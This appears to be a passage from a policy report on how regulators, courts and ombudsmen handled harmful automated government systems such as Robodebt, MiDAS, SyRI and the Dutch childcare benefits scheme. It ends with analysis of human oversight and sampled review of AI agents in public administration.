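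Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022) dates the blacklist violations from November 2013 to 27 February 2020. They ended before the authority had issued either fine, so the three sanctions in quick succession don't show that the tax office ignored the first two. The 2022 fine also can't have ended the blacklist. It could only punish the tax office and warn other agencies, and the warning had limited effect. Two years later, Dutch public bodies had still not properly assessed the risks of about half their AI systems.

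### Ireland's welfare card

Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the Department of Social Protection over its collection of facial templates and ordered it to stop. The templates are numerical descriptions of faces that software can compare, made from the photographs of people who register for the country's Public Services Card. The department held templates for about 70% of the population, according to The Journal (2025). In June 2025 the commission found that the department had no valid legal basis for collecting them, had not clearly told people how it would use them, and had written an incomplete risk assessment.

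The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning the Department of Social Protection* (2025) records a reprimand, fines of €550,000 and an order to stop processing the templates within nine months unless the department could identify a lawful basis. The commission found no evidence of poor security and did not object to the registration scheme in principle.

The fines come to about 15 cents for each person whose face the department had on file. The order was more serious because it threatened a system the department uses to establish people's identities. The nine months gave the department time to find another method without turning applicants away. But the condition about a lawful basis also gave the government a way to avoid the order, because a public body's lawful basis usually comes from legislation, and a government with a majority can ask parliament to pass it.

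By July 2025 the department was challenging the decision and said its use of the templates was legal, according to Biometric Update's *DSP challenges Irish data regulator's fine, says processing face biometrics is legal*. The inquiry had begun in July 2021, and the department had already changed its supplier of face-matching software by the time the commission published its decision.

### Britain's smaller fines

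Konisky and Teodoro searched years of pollution records for signs that regulators fine public bodies less, but Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), publicly announced that it would. The ICO enforces the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU. In June 2022 it began a two-year trial in which it generally avoided fining public bodies and relied more on warnings, reprimands and enforcement notices, which are legally binding orders.

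The commissioner, John Edwards, doubted that large fines deter public bodies as well as they deter companies, according to an open letter quoted in Civil Service World's *Information Commissioner's Office reviews public sector approach*. He also argued in the ICO's *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024) that fines can leave victims "punished twice". A hospital fined for leaking its patients' records, for example, has less to spend on those patients.

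The ICO fined public bodies £1.2 million during the trial and estimated that it could have fined them £23.2 million without the policy, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog to continue with its public sector approach*. That is a reduction of about 95%. About 60 public bodies received reprimands, which the ICO credits with real changes. Civil Service World's *ICO to continue 'minimal-fine regime' for public-sector bodies* reports that one council updated its procedures to stop staff from wrongly disclosing information about children, and that a National Health Service trust stopped sending sensitive information in bulk emails.

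The ICO evaluated its own trial in its *PSA post-implementation review report* (2024). Edwards concluded that the policy was not a "straightforward success or failure" and kept it, but promised to be clearer about when he would still fine a public body. Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner to continue with revised public sector approach* reports mixed responses to the trial. Under the current version, described in the ICO's *Public sector approach*, the ICO may reduce a public body's fine if the reduced fine is still "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

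The trial provides little evidence about deterrence. The policy covered the whole public sector at once, so no public bodies remained under the old rules for comparison. The council might have changed its procedures after an embarrassing leak whatever the ICO did. The published examples also involve careless disclosure, which public bodies usually want to fix.

Edwards has a point, but his argument leaves out the people whom the threat of a fine would have protected. That threat can also help managers get money for compliance, as it seems to have done at American federal facilities. Announcing a discount on fines weakens the threat. In the hypothetical case of the $100,000 filter, the agency complied only if it faced a fine of more than $520,000. If it expected to pay a twentieth of any fine, the official fine would have to exceed $10 million.

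The case against fines doesn't apply to orders. An enforcement notice takes no money from a service beyond the cost of complying, and a notice that bars an agency from using a faulty model protects the next claimant. A reprimand, like a Crown censure, won't do much to restrain a body determined to carry on. In AI cases, a regulator that gives up most of its fines should compensate by issuing more orders to stop.

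### Europol's data and the order lawmakers undid

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data it held. Europol analyses information that national police forces send it. Some of these datasets are huge and include people who have done nothing wrong, such as those whose numbers are stored in a suspect's phone. Europol's 2016 regulation required it to sort people into categories and prohibited it from keeping data on anyone who fit none of them.

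The European Data Protection Supervisor decided on 3 January 2022, after an inquiry opened on its own initiative, that Europol had broken the Europol Regulation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *EDPS v Parliament and Council* (2023). The supervisor told Europol to delete, within a fixed time, data about people with no established link to a crime.

Member states considered the data crucial to their investigations. The French government, then chairing the Council of member state ministers, prepared a legal solution. Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing, European Data Protection Supervisor challenges Europol's new mandate* reports that the European Parliament and the Council amended Europol's regulation within months, over the opposition of the Greens. The new provisions let member states retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had already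 shared with it. This legalised what the supervisor's order had prohibited, so lawmakers did not need to cancel the order.

The supervisor went to court on 16 September 2022. It argued that lawmakers had infringed its independence and powers, according to eucrim's *General Court*. A year later the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed the case without deciding whether the new provisions were lawful. The judges held that the supervisor had no special right to challenge legislation and that the provisions did not directly affect its legal situation. This is a strange result, because the supervisor's own order had just lost its effect and hardly anyone was better placed to object.

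The supervisor appealed, relying partly on a 1990 judgment about institutional balance that let the European Parliament sue to defend its own powers, although the treaty did not then provide for it. The supervisor's right to sue was still in dispute on 8 May 2025, forty months after the order, when Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona gave his non-binding advice to the Court of Justice. *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona* (2025) recommends letting the supervisor sue and sending the case back to the General Court, as Riehle explains in *AG*.

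Lawmakers had a defensible reason to intervene. The supervisor had applied the 2016 rules, and elected politicians are entitled to decide that those rules make police work too difficult. They also had to act in public, by recorded vote, which is better than Europol quietly keeping the data. Congress did much the same when it exempted the Tellico Dam from the Endangered Species Act.

Retroactive permission is harder to defend than a new rule for future data. It rewards an agency for keeping data it should not have until politicians make it legal, and the next agency to receive such an order will remember that. The supervisor could have reduced this temptation by demanding immediate deletion, but then Europol could not have recovered the data if the supervisor had been wrong. An order to lock the data away during the dispute would be fairer to both sides. This is easier with AI, because an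 agency can switch a suspended model back on if it wins. A regulator can therefore reasonably require the agency to suspend the model at once, before the legislature has time to act.

### The AI Act's supervisors and registers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules specific to AI. It classifies certain uses as "high-risk", including decisions about public benefits and many uses in policing and migration. Much of the software tax offices use may fall outside this category, because the Act's preamble doesn't treat their administrative work as law enforcement. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended several of the Act's rules for public bodies on 27 July.

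Each EU country chooses its own AI supervisors, but for policing, migration, border control and the courts, *Article 74* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires it to appoint either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, including independence. A police ministry therefore can't supervise its own face-matching software. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's institutions, except the Court of Justice when it acts as a court.

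These supervisors can get a developer's documentation, training data and test data. They can also see the source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have not been enough. An equality body that suspects discrimination can obtain documents too. Since the amendment, its requests under the Act go through the AI supervisor, which adds a step but means the equality body doesn't have to work out which company to ask.

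Some AI agents will have two supervisors. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the European Commission's AI Office now generally supervises that company, while a national supervisor oversees the agency using the system. If such an agent starts rejecting valid benefit claims, the national supervisor can investigate the benefits agency but must ask the AI Office to act against the company. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. In four months, an agent handling 1,000 claims a day would process about 120,000.

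Public bodies must register a high-risk use of AI in an EU database before it starts, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. Uses in critical infrastructure go in national registers instead. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and national supervisors can read. Police, migration and border authorities may also leave out some details, including the summaries of their impact assessments, according to Statewatch's *Annex II*. Secrecy is easier to justify for a particular investigation than for the fact that a border force uses a lie detector or a risk score at all. Despite its faults, the American inventory revealed who supplied ICE's facial recognition app.

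A developer can also decide that a system on the high-risk list is not actually high-risk, as American agencies did 110 times in their 2025 inventories. The developer must still register the system and document its assessment, which national authorities can request. But the 2026 amendment removed the short summary of the developer's reasons from the register, so the public will be able to see that a developer claimed an exemption but not judge whether the claim is sound.

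### Fines and deadlines for public bodies

The Act requires each country to decide "to what extent" its authorities can fine national public bodies, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*. The 2026 amendment did not change this provision. A country could presumably allow no fines at all, although the wording is less explicit than the GDPR's, which lets countries decide *whether* to allow them. Such a country would still need other penalties, such as warnings, because the Act requires effective penalties for every kind of violation.

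EU institutions have no such choice, and the EDPS has been able to fine them since 2 August 2025, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 100*. The limits are €1.5 million for a prohibited use of AI and €750,000 for anything else, according to CMS, a law firm. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for a prohibited use. Under the Act, a fine must also not affect the institution's effective operation, a rule that puts Edwards's argument about public services into law. A fine that stays within that rule is unlikely to deter an institution, and the money goes back into the EU budget that pays for most of these institutions.

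The deadlines, as amended, are these:

| Date | What applies to public bodies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on particular uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Fines on EU institutions; deadline for countries to name their supervisors |
| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for high-risk uses such as benefits, policing and migration (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2030 | The same rules for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |
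| 31 December 2030 | AI in the EU's large shared databases, if in use before 2 August 2027 |

The duty to register high-risk systems formally began in August 2026, because the amendment postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI and registration is in a different section. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so an agency could plausibly argue that it has nothing to register until December 2027.

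The amendment attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and the late appointment of national supervisors. The second reason is uncomfortable because governments were responsible for those appointments, and their own ministries are among the bodies that gained 16 months from the delay.

Public authorities must bring high-risk systems that were in use before the main rules apply into compliance by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed, but a private user such as a bank never has to comply for such a system unless its design changes significantly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* sets a later deadline than August 2030 for the EU's databases, several of which hold data on migrants and visa applicants.

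Agencies can still use the rule to delay compliance, because the exemption covers a type of system rather than each copy. If a vendor sells one copy of a benefits model before December 2027, an agency could buy the same model in 2029 and have until August 2030 to comply. A significant change to the design ends the exemption early. Vendors often replace the models underneath AI agents, so AI agents should lose the exemption sooner than old scoring models do. But a vendor that wants to keep the exemption has an incentive to call the new model a minor update.

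## Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen after people are harmed

A data protection authority can order an agency to stop using someone's data, but a person who has lost a benefit mostly wants the money back. To get it, they can usually appeal the decision, ask a court to review it, or complain to an ombudsman.

An appeal often starts inside the agency and then goes to a tribunal, which is cheaper and less formal than a court. The tribunal looks at the facts again and can replace the agency's decision with its own. It can therefore cancel a debt or restore a payment, but only for the person who appealed.

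In judicial review, a court asks whether the agency acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. The judge can cancel the decision and send it back to the agency, or declare the rule behind it invalid. Later courts follow the ruling, so it can help people who never sued. But judicial review rarely brings compensation. Someone who fell behind on rent because of a false debt usually has to claim damages separately, and the government may invoke sovereign immunity.

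An ombudsman charges nothing and can examine a whole programme. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who covers federal agencies, can open an investigation without waiting for a complaint and can demand documents. He can't force an agency to follow his recommendations, but if it ignores them, he can take the matter to the prime minister and Parliament.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme the Australian government began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare. A program took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits in the second half. The program would assume they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Unless they could prove otherwise, often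 with payslips years old, they would get a bill.

The Department of Social Services had legal advice in late 2014 that this method did not fit the law. In 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal decisions, began questioning the method. On 8 March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, gave the first of his five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The minister Bill Shorten complained in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the government had neither appealed nor changed its policy. He cited at least 424 tribunal rulings against the method. His party had been in opposition at the time, but the figure comes from the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that later investigated the scheme.

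The decision not to appeal also kept the rulings out of the news. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The rulings were not widely read inside the government either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews for the department that collected the debts, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

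The Ombudsman opened an investigation into Robodebt in early 2017 and asked the departments why they believed the scheme was legal. According to InnovationAus' *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat*, some officials stalled and withheld documents, including advice that cast doubt on the scheme's entire legal basis. In his report that April, the Ombudsman criticised how the department treated people but did not find the scheme unlawful. The government then cited the report to defend the scheme.

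Nine years later the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, which it called serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, neither Wilson nor the other official the commission found corrupt will face charges over their conduct, because key admissions they made to the commission are not admissible in a criminal trial. An ombudsman's legal right to documents is much less useful if officials can hide the important ones without going to prison and, for years, without harm to their reputations.

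Robodebt ended with the second case brought against it in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, but the department recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato then brought a similar case. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaged income alone to raise debts, and days later it conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful.

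Canberra Daily reports that by then the scheme had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people. The government promised refunds in May 2020. It later settled a class action for A$112 million on top of the refunds, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) says Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, was dismayed at how little the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other checks had done to hinder the scheme.

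### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch Tax Administration paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and reclaimed the money if it suspected fraud. From 2013 officials used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications to examine, and for part of that time the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill could lose the allowance for the whole year and owe tens of thousands of euros.

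Unlike the Australian tribunal, the Council of State, the highest court for these appeals, sided with the agency. For years it accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law, so a parent who appealed all the way could still lose. The National Ombudsman, by contrast, recommended compensation in an August 2017 report on 232 families whose allowance the tax office had stopped after investigating a single childminding agency. The tax office's own legal adviser had reached a similar view in a memo that March, but the tax office still did not compensate the families at the time.

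In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the tax office could reduce an allowance in proportion to what the parent had failed to pay. A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), blamed officials and ministers, as well as the lawmakers who wrote the rules and the judges who upheld them. The government resigned a month later. By then it had offered each wronged parent at least €30,000, and it has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The privacy fines on the tax office went to the treasury, not the parents.

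The affair shows the risk of relying on human review. Officials and judges examined many of these cases individually and still decided them harshly, because they agreed on a bad rule.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. MiDAS looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, sent out questionnaires, and could find people guilty of fraud if they didn't reply. Many of the notices went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work, and anyone who never saw the accusation would easily miss the deadline to appeal. The agency then took money from their wages and tax refunds, and charged penalties of up to four times the alleged overpayment.

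About 40,000 people were falsely accused between 2013 and 2015, according to Michigan Public (2022). One of them, surnamed Vela, described working 12-hour days once the deductions started. Claimants sued in 2015, and that year the agency stopped letting the computer make fraud findings by itself. It eventually returned the money it had taken, but the state fought any further compensation. Dana Nessel called the agency's conduct an "egregious act" when she ran for attorney general in 2018, but once in office she defended the state against the claimants.

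The case went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In April 2019 the court allowed the class action but limited it to people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). Anyone who had lost money earlier had missed a six-month limit on claims against the state. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that if the state violates those rights, "it is liable for the harm it causes", according to a news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

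The parties settled for $20 million, which Judge Douglas Shapiro approved in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared it (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), an average of about $6,700 each before legal fees. Shapiro congratulated the lawyers on a full settlement or better for everyone they could represent (MIRS, 2024, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*), but they could represent only about one in 13 of the people accused. The time limit penalized claimants who were slow to discover a wrong that the agency had done little to tell them about.

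### Australia's cancelled jobseeker payments

Australia's next failure was much smaller than Robodebt, and the Ombudsman documented it in unusual detail. People on unemployment benefits must attend appointments and look for work. The law used to require the government to reduce or cancel someone's payment if they repeatedly failed to do so without a reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may" in that law, so an official had to consider whether cancelling was the right response, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but come in that afternoon.

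Nobody changed the software, so when an official recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment automatically, and the person lost at least four weeks of income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces the mistake to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which wrote the policy. DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording required. Services Australia, which runs the payments, called it "critically important" to discuss the change, but apparently dropped the matter after DEWR told it that no processes would change.

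The agencies' quality checks missed the error for a similar reason. DEWR's checks focused mainly on whether the content of decisions was appropriate and lawful, not on whether the software complied with the legislation. Services Australia did check whether decisions were supported by legislation, but both agencies assumed that the automated cancellations were consistent with it. An auditor who judged the cancellations by the agencies' written procedures would have passed all of them.

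In September 2023, two months after the Robodebt Royal Commission published its report, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter noticed the problem and warned the department. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on it, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July. It did not announce the pause publicly, and it first briefed the Ombudsman on 27 November, more than 14 months after the warning. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused at the first warning, but he was sure it should have acted soon after receiving the draft advice. While DEWR waited, people already below the poverty line bore the risk.

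The system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of this group but only about 16% of people using the employment service. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that DEWR and Services Australia had repaid A$872,963.80 to 604 people by 1 December 2025. That averages about A$1,445 each, roughly the four weeks of benefit they had lost, with little or nothing for late fees, borrowing or distress.

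DEWR compensated only people whose payments it thought an official would not have cancelled under the new law. It had a legal reason, because the compensation scheme it used requires proof of actual loss, and some of the cancellations might have happened anyway. The Ombudsman still found the approach unfair. People had to find old records to challenge a refusal or claim further losses, up to three years after an error that was entirely the government's. The first letter DEWR sent them did not give the date of the cancellation.

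### How long people waited

These dates come from official inquiries, court rulings and government announcements:

| System | Early warning | Practice stopped | Wait | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal advice, late 2014 | November 2019 | About 5 years | Refunds promised in May 2020 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | October 2019, when the court rejected the all-or-nothing rule | 26 months | General offer in December 2020 |
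| Michigan fraud findings | Lawsuit, 2015 | 2015 | Less than a year | Damages approved in January 2024 |
| Jobseeker cancellations | Outside lawyers, September 2023 | July 2024 | Almost 10 months | First letters to victims in June 2025 |

The waits start at different points, so they don't rank the governments fairly. Robodebt's starts with a warning given before the scheme began, while Michigan's starts with a lawsuit filed after the system had been accusing people for well over a year. But compensation always took longer than stopping the practice, and in Michigan it took more than eight years.

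### Why winning one case did not stop a system

An agency can lose every appeal and still keep most of the money it wrongly collected if few people appeal. Suppose it wrongly bills 100,000 people A$2,000 each, and 1% of them appeal and win. It gives up A$2 million and keeps A$198 million. A ruling that applied to everyone would cost it the full A$200 million. An official who thinks only about the budget would therefore rather lose many individual appeals than risk such a ruling, even if a lawyer says the agency could win.

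People who win their cases can't easily see what is happening to everyone else. Masterton could tell that her own debt was wrong, but only the department and the tribunal could count how often the same method had failed. The 424 rulings on Robodebt amount to about one for every 1,000 people who paid. A jobseeker whose payment was cancelled had even less information, because the cancellation didn't show that an official had skipped a decision the law required. The Ombudsman also found that Services Australia's letters did not explain penalties well enough.

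Settlement makes this worse because when an agency offers to drop a false debt, someone with a small income would be sensible to accept, but accepting ends a case that might have helped others. Amato's case could succeed for everyone because the flaw was in the method rather than in the details of her file, and because a legal aid service was paying for lawyers who wanted a ruling that applied generally.

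There is a reasonable argument for limiting a tribunal's order to one person, since tribunal members make mistakes and sometimes disagree, and it would be strange if any one of them could halt a national programme. But the argument depends on the agency appealing when it thinks a member is wrong, so that a higher body can settle the question. Robodebt's administrators wanted to act on their disagreement without risking an appeal. A legislature could close this gap by requiring an agency that repeatedly loses on the same point to appeal or change its practice within, say, 60 days, and to publish its choice.

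*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people are more likely to accept automated government if they have an impartial second look and "remedies that fix both outcomes and rules". In Robodebt, the tribunal could fix only outcomes. The Ombudsman could recommend changing the rules, but he needed honest answers from the departments to know what to recommend.

### The Dutch court that stopped SyRI

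SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined records from many Dutch public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The authorities used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. They did not publish the risk model or tell people that it had flagged them.

In 2018 a group of civil-liberties organisations sued the state, and a large trade union joined them. They challenged the legislation that authorised SyRI, so they did not have to find a person whom the system had wrongly flagged. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state had disclosed so little that neither the court nor the public could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated, and the law had too few safeguards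 to make up for this. The court held that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

This suit avoided the obstacles that had protected Robodebt from legal challenge. The state could not end it by cancelling someone's debt, and the plaintiffs did not need to find a pattern of errors that only the state could count. Secrecy hurt the state's case, because the court treated the lack of information as a reason to doubt the law. Environmental groups had a similar advantage when they sued over the rusting ships in Suisun Bay.

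The judgment still has limits as a model for others. It took almost two years and a well-organised coalition, and many countries don't let organisations sue unless someone can show they were personally harmed. It also stopped only SyRI, not the separate model that the tax office was using for childcare benefits. And after a court strikes down a badly drafted surveillance law, lawmakers can try again with more safeguards, or what they say are more safeguards. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a new law on sharing data between public bodies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

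### What had changed by late 2026

Australia has done the most to strengthen its Ombudsman. Since 15 February 2025, the heads and staff of federal agencies have had a legal duty to use their "best endeavours" to assist him, and he has had wider powers to obtain information, according to Fellows in *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25*. These changes address the 2017 failure, when officials hid the legal advice. They may do less about the 2024 one, because DEWR kept quiet before there was any investigation to assist. A duty to report suspected systemic errors within a fixed number of days would help more in such cases.

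The government also abolished the old tribunal in October 2024. Its replacement has a panel that can rehear cases raising wider problems in how agencies make decisions, which makes an important ruling more likely to affect people other than the claimant.

The Australian government has been slow to regulate automated decisions. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for them and a body to monitor them, and the government accepted both. A review for *Use of automated decision-making by government*, a paper by the Attorney-General's Department, found 46 Australian laws that authorise automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without. In July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission reported, the government again listed the framework among its plans (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

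In the meantime the government had introduced a tool that sets the level of support for older people living at home. For most of a year, staff could not override results they believed were wrong. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed overrides, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect", as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports. UTS (2026) published a warning in June that a bill on disability support would also remove many of the protections that apply when a human makes the decision.

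Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 to set common rules for automated decisions. It would require risk assessments and explanations, and would generally forbid agencies to automate decisions that call for judgment, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The ban would have covered the jobseeker error, but DEWR did not realise it was automating a judgment, so the ban would have helped only if someone had compared the software with the new wording of the law. The bill also needs support from a government that prefers to write its own framework.

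Disclosure will improve sooner, because privacy policies in Australia must include key details about automated decisions from 10 December 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). This should help journalists and lawyers find automated systems, though few people read a privacy policy before a decision affects them, for example by stopping a payment. New Zealand is at an earlier stage and asked its Law Commission in April 2026 to review how government should use automated decisions.

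The 2022 law also required DEWR's head to issue digital safeguards for jobseekers covering fairness, transparency and bias. DEWR had a draft when the Royal Commission reported, but postponed it to stay consistent with the government's wider response to Robodebt. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the safeguards and revised them later. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026. On 26 October, with the safeguards still unfinished, it resumed cancelling payments when people fail to re-engage within four weeks of a suspension, according to DEWR's *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance Framework*. The cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful remain paused, and DEWR expects to restart them in early 2027.

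## What changes when the system acts without step-by-step approval

Australia's jobseeker software skipped one decision that Parliament had given to an official, and an AI agent could skip several in a single case. An agent handling a benefit claim might look up the claimant's earnings, conclude that two records refer to the same job, write to ask for payslips, treat silence as a refusal and stop the payment. An official can check a scoring model's output before acting on it, but can check an agent's conclusions before it acts only if somebody has built in a pause.

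People can still set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch the agent work, inspect the result or investigate afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that they see something different at each of these points. An official who approves the plan to check earnings and request payslips can't tell that the agent will later match the wrong records. An official who confirms the stopped payment sees the last step but may not see the bad match behind it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if they arrive after the change that matters.

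*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends requiring a person's decision at fixed points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and loosening approval for agents that prove reliable. The benefits agent could search records freely but would need a person's approval before stopping a payment. This is sensible, but much depends on who judges which actions are reversible. An agency might class a stopped payment as reversible because it can pay the arrears later, but the claimant may have lost a flat by then.

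Few studies have tested any of this in government. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in public administration from 2019 to 2025, and none of them studied agents. The review may have missed recent studies of agents, which have had less time to collect citations. Officials can read every answer a chatbot gives, but with agents "the oversight point has moved", so findings about chatbots don't carry over.

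### What German officials described

The closest evidence comes from *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025), which reports interviews with six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. Project teams in these agencies went to the privacy, security or accessibility unit for oversight when they started a project, used a new kind of data, added a feature or moved from a trial to wider use. The units had significant power, including vetoes, but they generally treated oversight as finished once they had approved a project. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI specifically.

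The officials often described the relationship between project teams and these compliance units as adversarial. Some teams scaled back their plans before showing them to a unit. That may have stopped some bad ideas early, but it also meant the unit never saw the original plans.

From the research literature, Schmitz and colleagues identify five tasks that agencies must handle to use agents responsibly:

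- dividing responsibility among the departments that run parts of the system
- testing the whole system on its real task before launch
- protecting it from manipulation and data theft
- keeping its actions visible while it runs
- having outsiders audit it

Agencies can probably handle security and occasional audits within their existing units. Visibility into what an agent does is harder to maintain because the agent produces events all day, and a separate unit can't meet to review each one. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want the departments that use an agent to do much of the daily oversight, with some central coordination. There is reason to doubt this would work, because officials in the same interviews reported that staff outside the digital units had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and regarded supervising imperfect software as one more burden.

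Six interviews can't show how common these problems are, even in Germany. All six officials had taken a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. They described how their agencies oversee ordinary digital projects, and Schmitz and colleagues inferred from this what AI agents would change. Still, auditors found a similar gap in monitoring at the Australian tax office.

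### How quickly errors add up

An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong makes 50 wrong decisions a day, or 18,250 a year. If nobody checks its work between reviews, the time between reviews largely determines how many people a fault can harm. A weekly review limits the damage to about 350 wrong decisions if the reviewers find the fault and the agency acts at once. A delay of almost ten months, like the Australian employment department's, would add nearly 15,000.

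Reviewers can't reread everything, but a random sample can detect a fault. If *e* is the error rate and *n* is the number of cases in the sample, the chance of including at least one error is

*1 − (1 − e)ⁿ*

If the error rate is 0.5%, a random sample of 600 cases has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. At 20 minutes a case, checking the sample would take one person about five weeks, or 25 people one day.

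The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half of them, the chance of finding one falls to about 78%, and if they recognise one in ten, it falls to 26%. If they believe the same wrong rule as the agent, the chance is zero however many files they read. Dutch officials and judges were in that position when they applied the all-or-nothing rule to childcare benefits. Sometimes reviewers have no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where a reviewer must protect candidates' rights under EU discrimination law. That law depends heavily on context, so the reviewer can't simply adopt the developer's statistical measure of fairness.

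A random sample can reveal errors without showing that they cluster in one group. Suppose all 50 daily errors fall on the 200 claimants who have two employers. A random sample of 600 still has a 95% chance of containing an error, but it will include only about 12 of these claimants and three errors. The reviewers may report a tolerable error rate of 0.5% without noticing that it is 25% for people with two jobs. If they sampled that group separately, 11 cases would give them a 95% chance of finding an error, but they would have to suspect the group first. If the group were smaller, the random sample might not include any of its errors.

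The usual remedy is to take extra cases from rare groups and weight the results. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, did this when testing how an AI model sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into policy topics. A simple random sample would have included about two questions on culture, so Yorke took all 15 in the archive.

Agencies might prefer to send reviewers only the cases where the model seems unsure, but Yorke's experiment shows that this can guarantee little human review. The experiment compared eight set-ups of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included worked examples. Their accuracy against human coding ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but with the same confidence threshold, the share of questions they would have sent to a person ranged from 0.9% to 41%. At those rates, an agent making 10,000 decisions a day would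 send reviewers anywhere from 90 to 4,100 of them. Some of the gap comes from the way Yorke extracted the scores, which were not always the model's confidence in its final answer. An agency could easily make the same mistake, and the accuracy figure would not reveal it.

### Whether people can do the reviewing

Governments often answer worries about automation by requiring a human to check the result. Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people often can't do the checking they require. People defer to bad recommendations and sometimes override good ones, in ways that can make decisions less fair. Green also argued that the policies create a false sense of security, so an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame a front-line worker when it goes wrong. Green later gave a more ordinary reason for poor checking, which is that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule"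 with many cases (quoted in Hindi 2025, *Green*).

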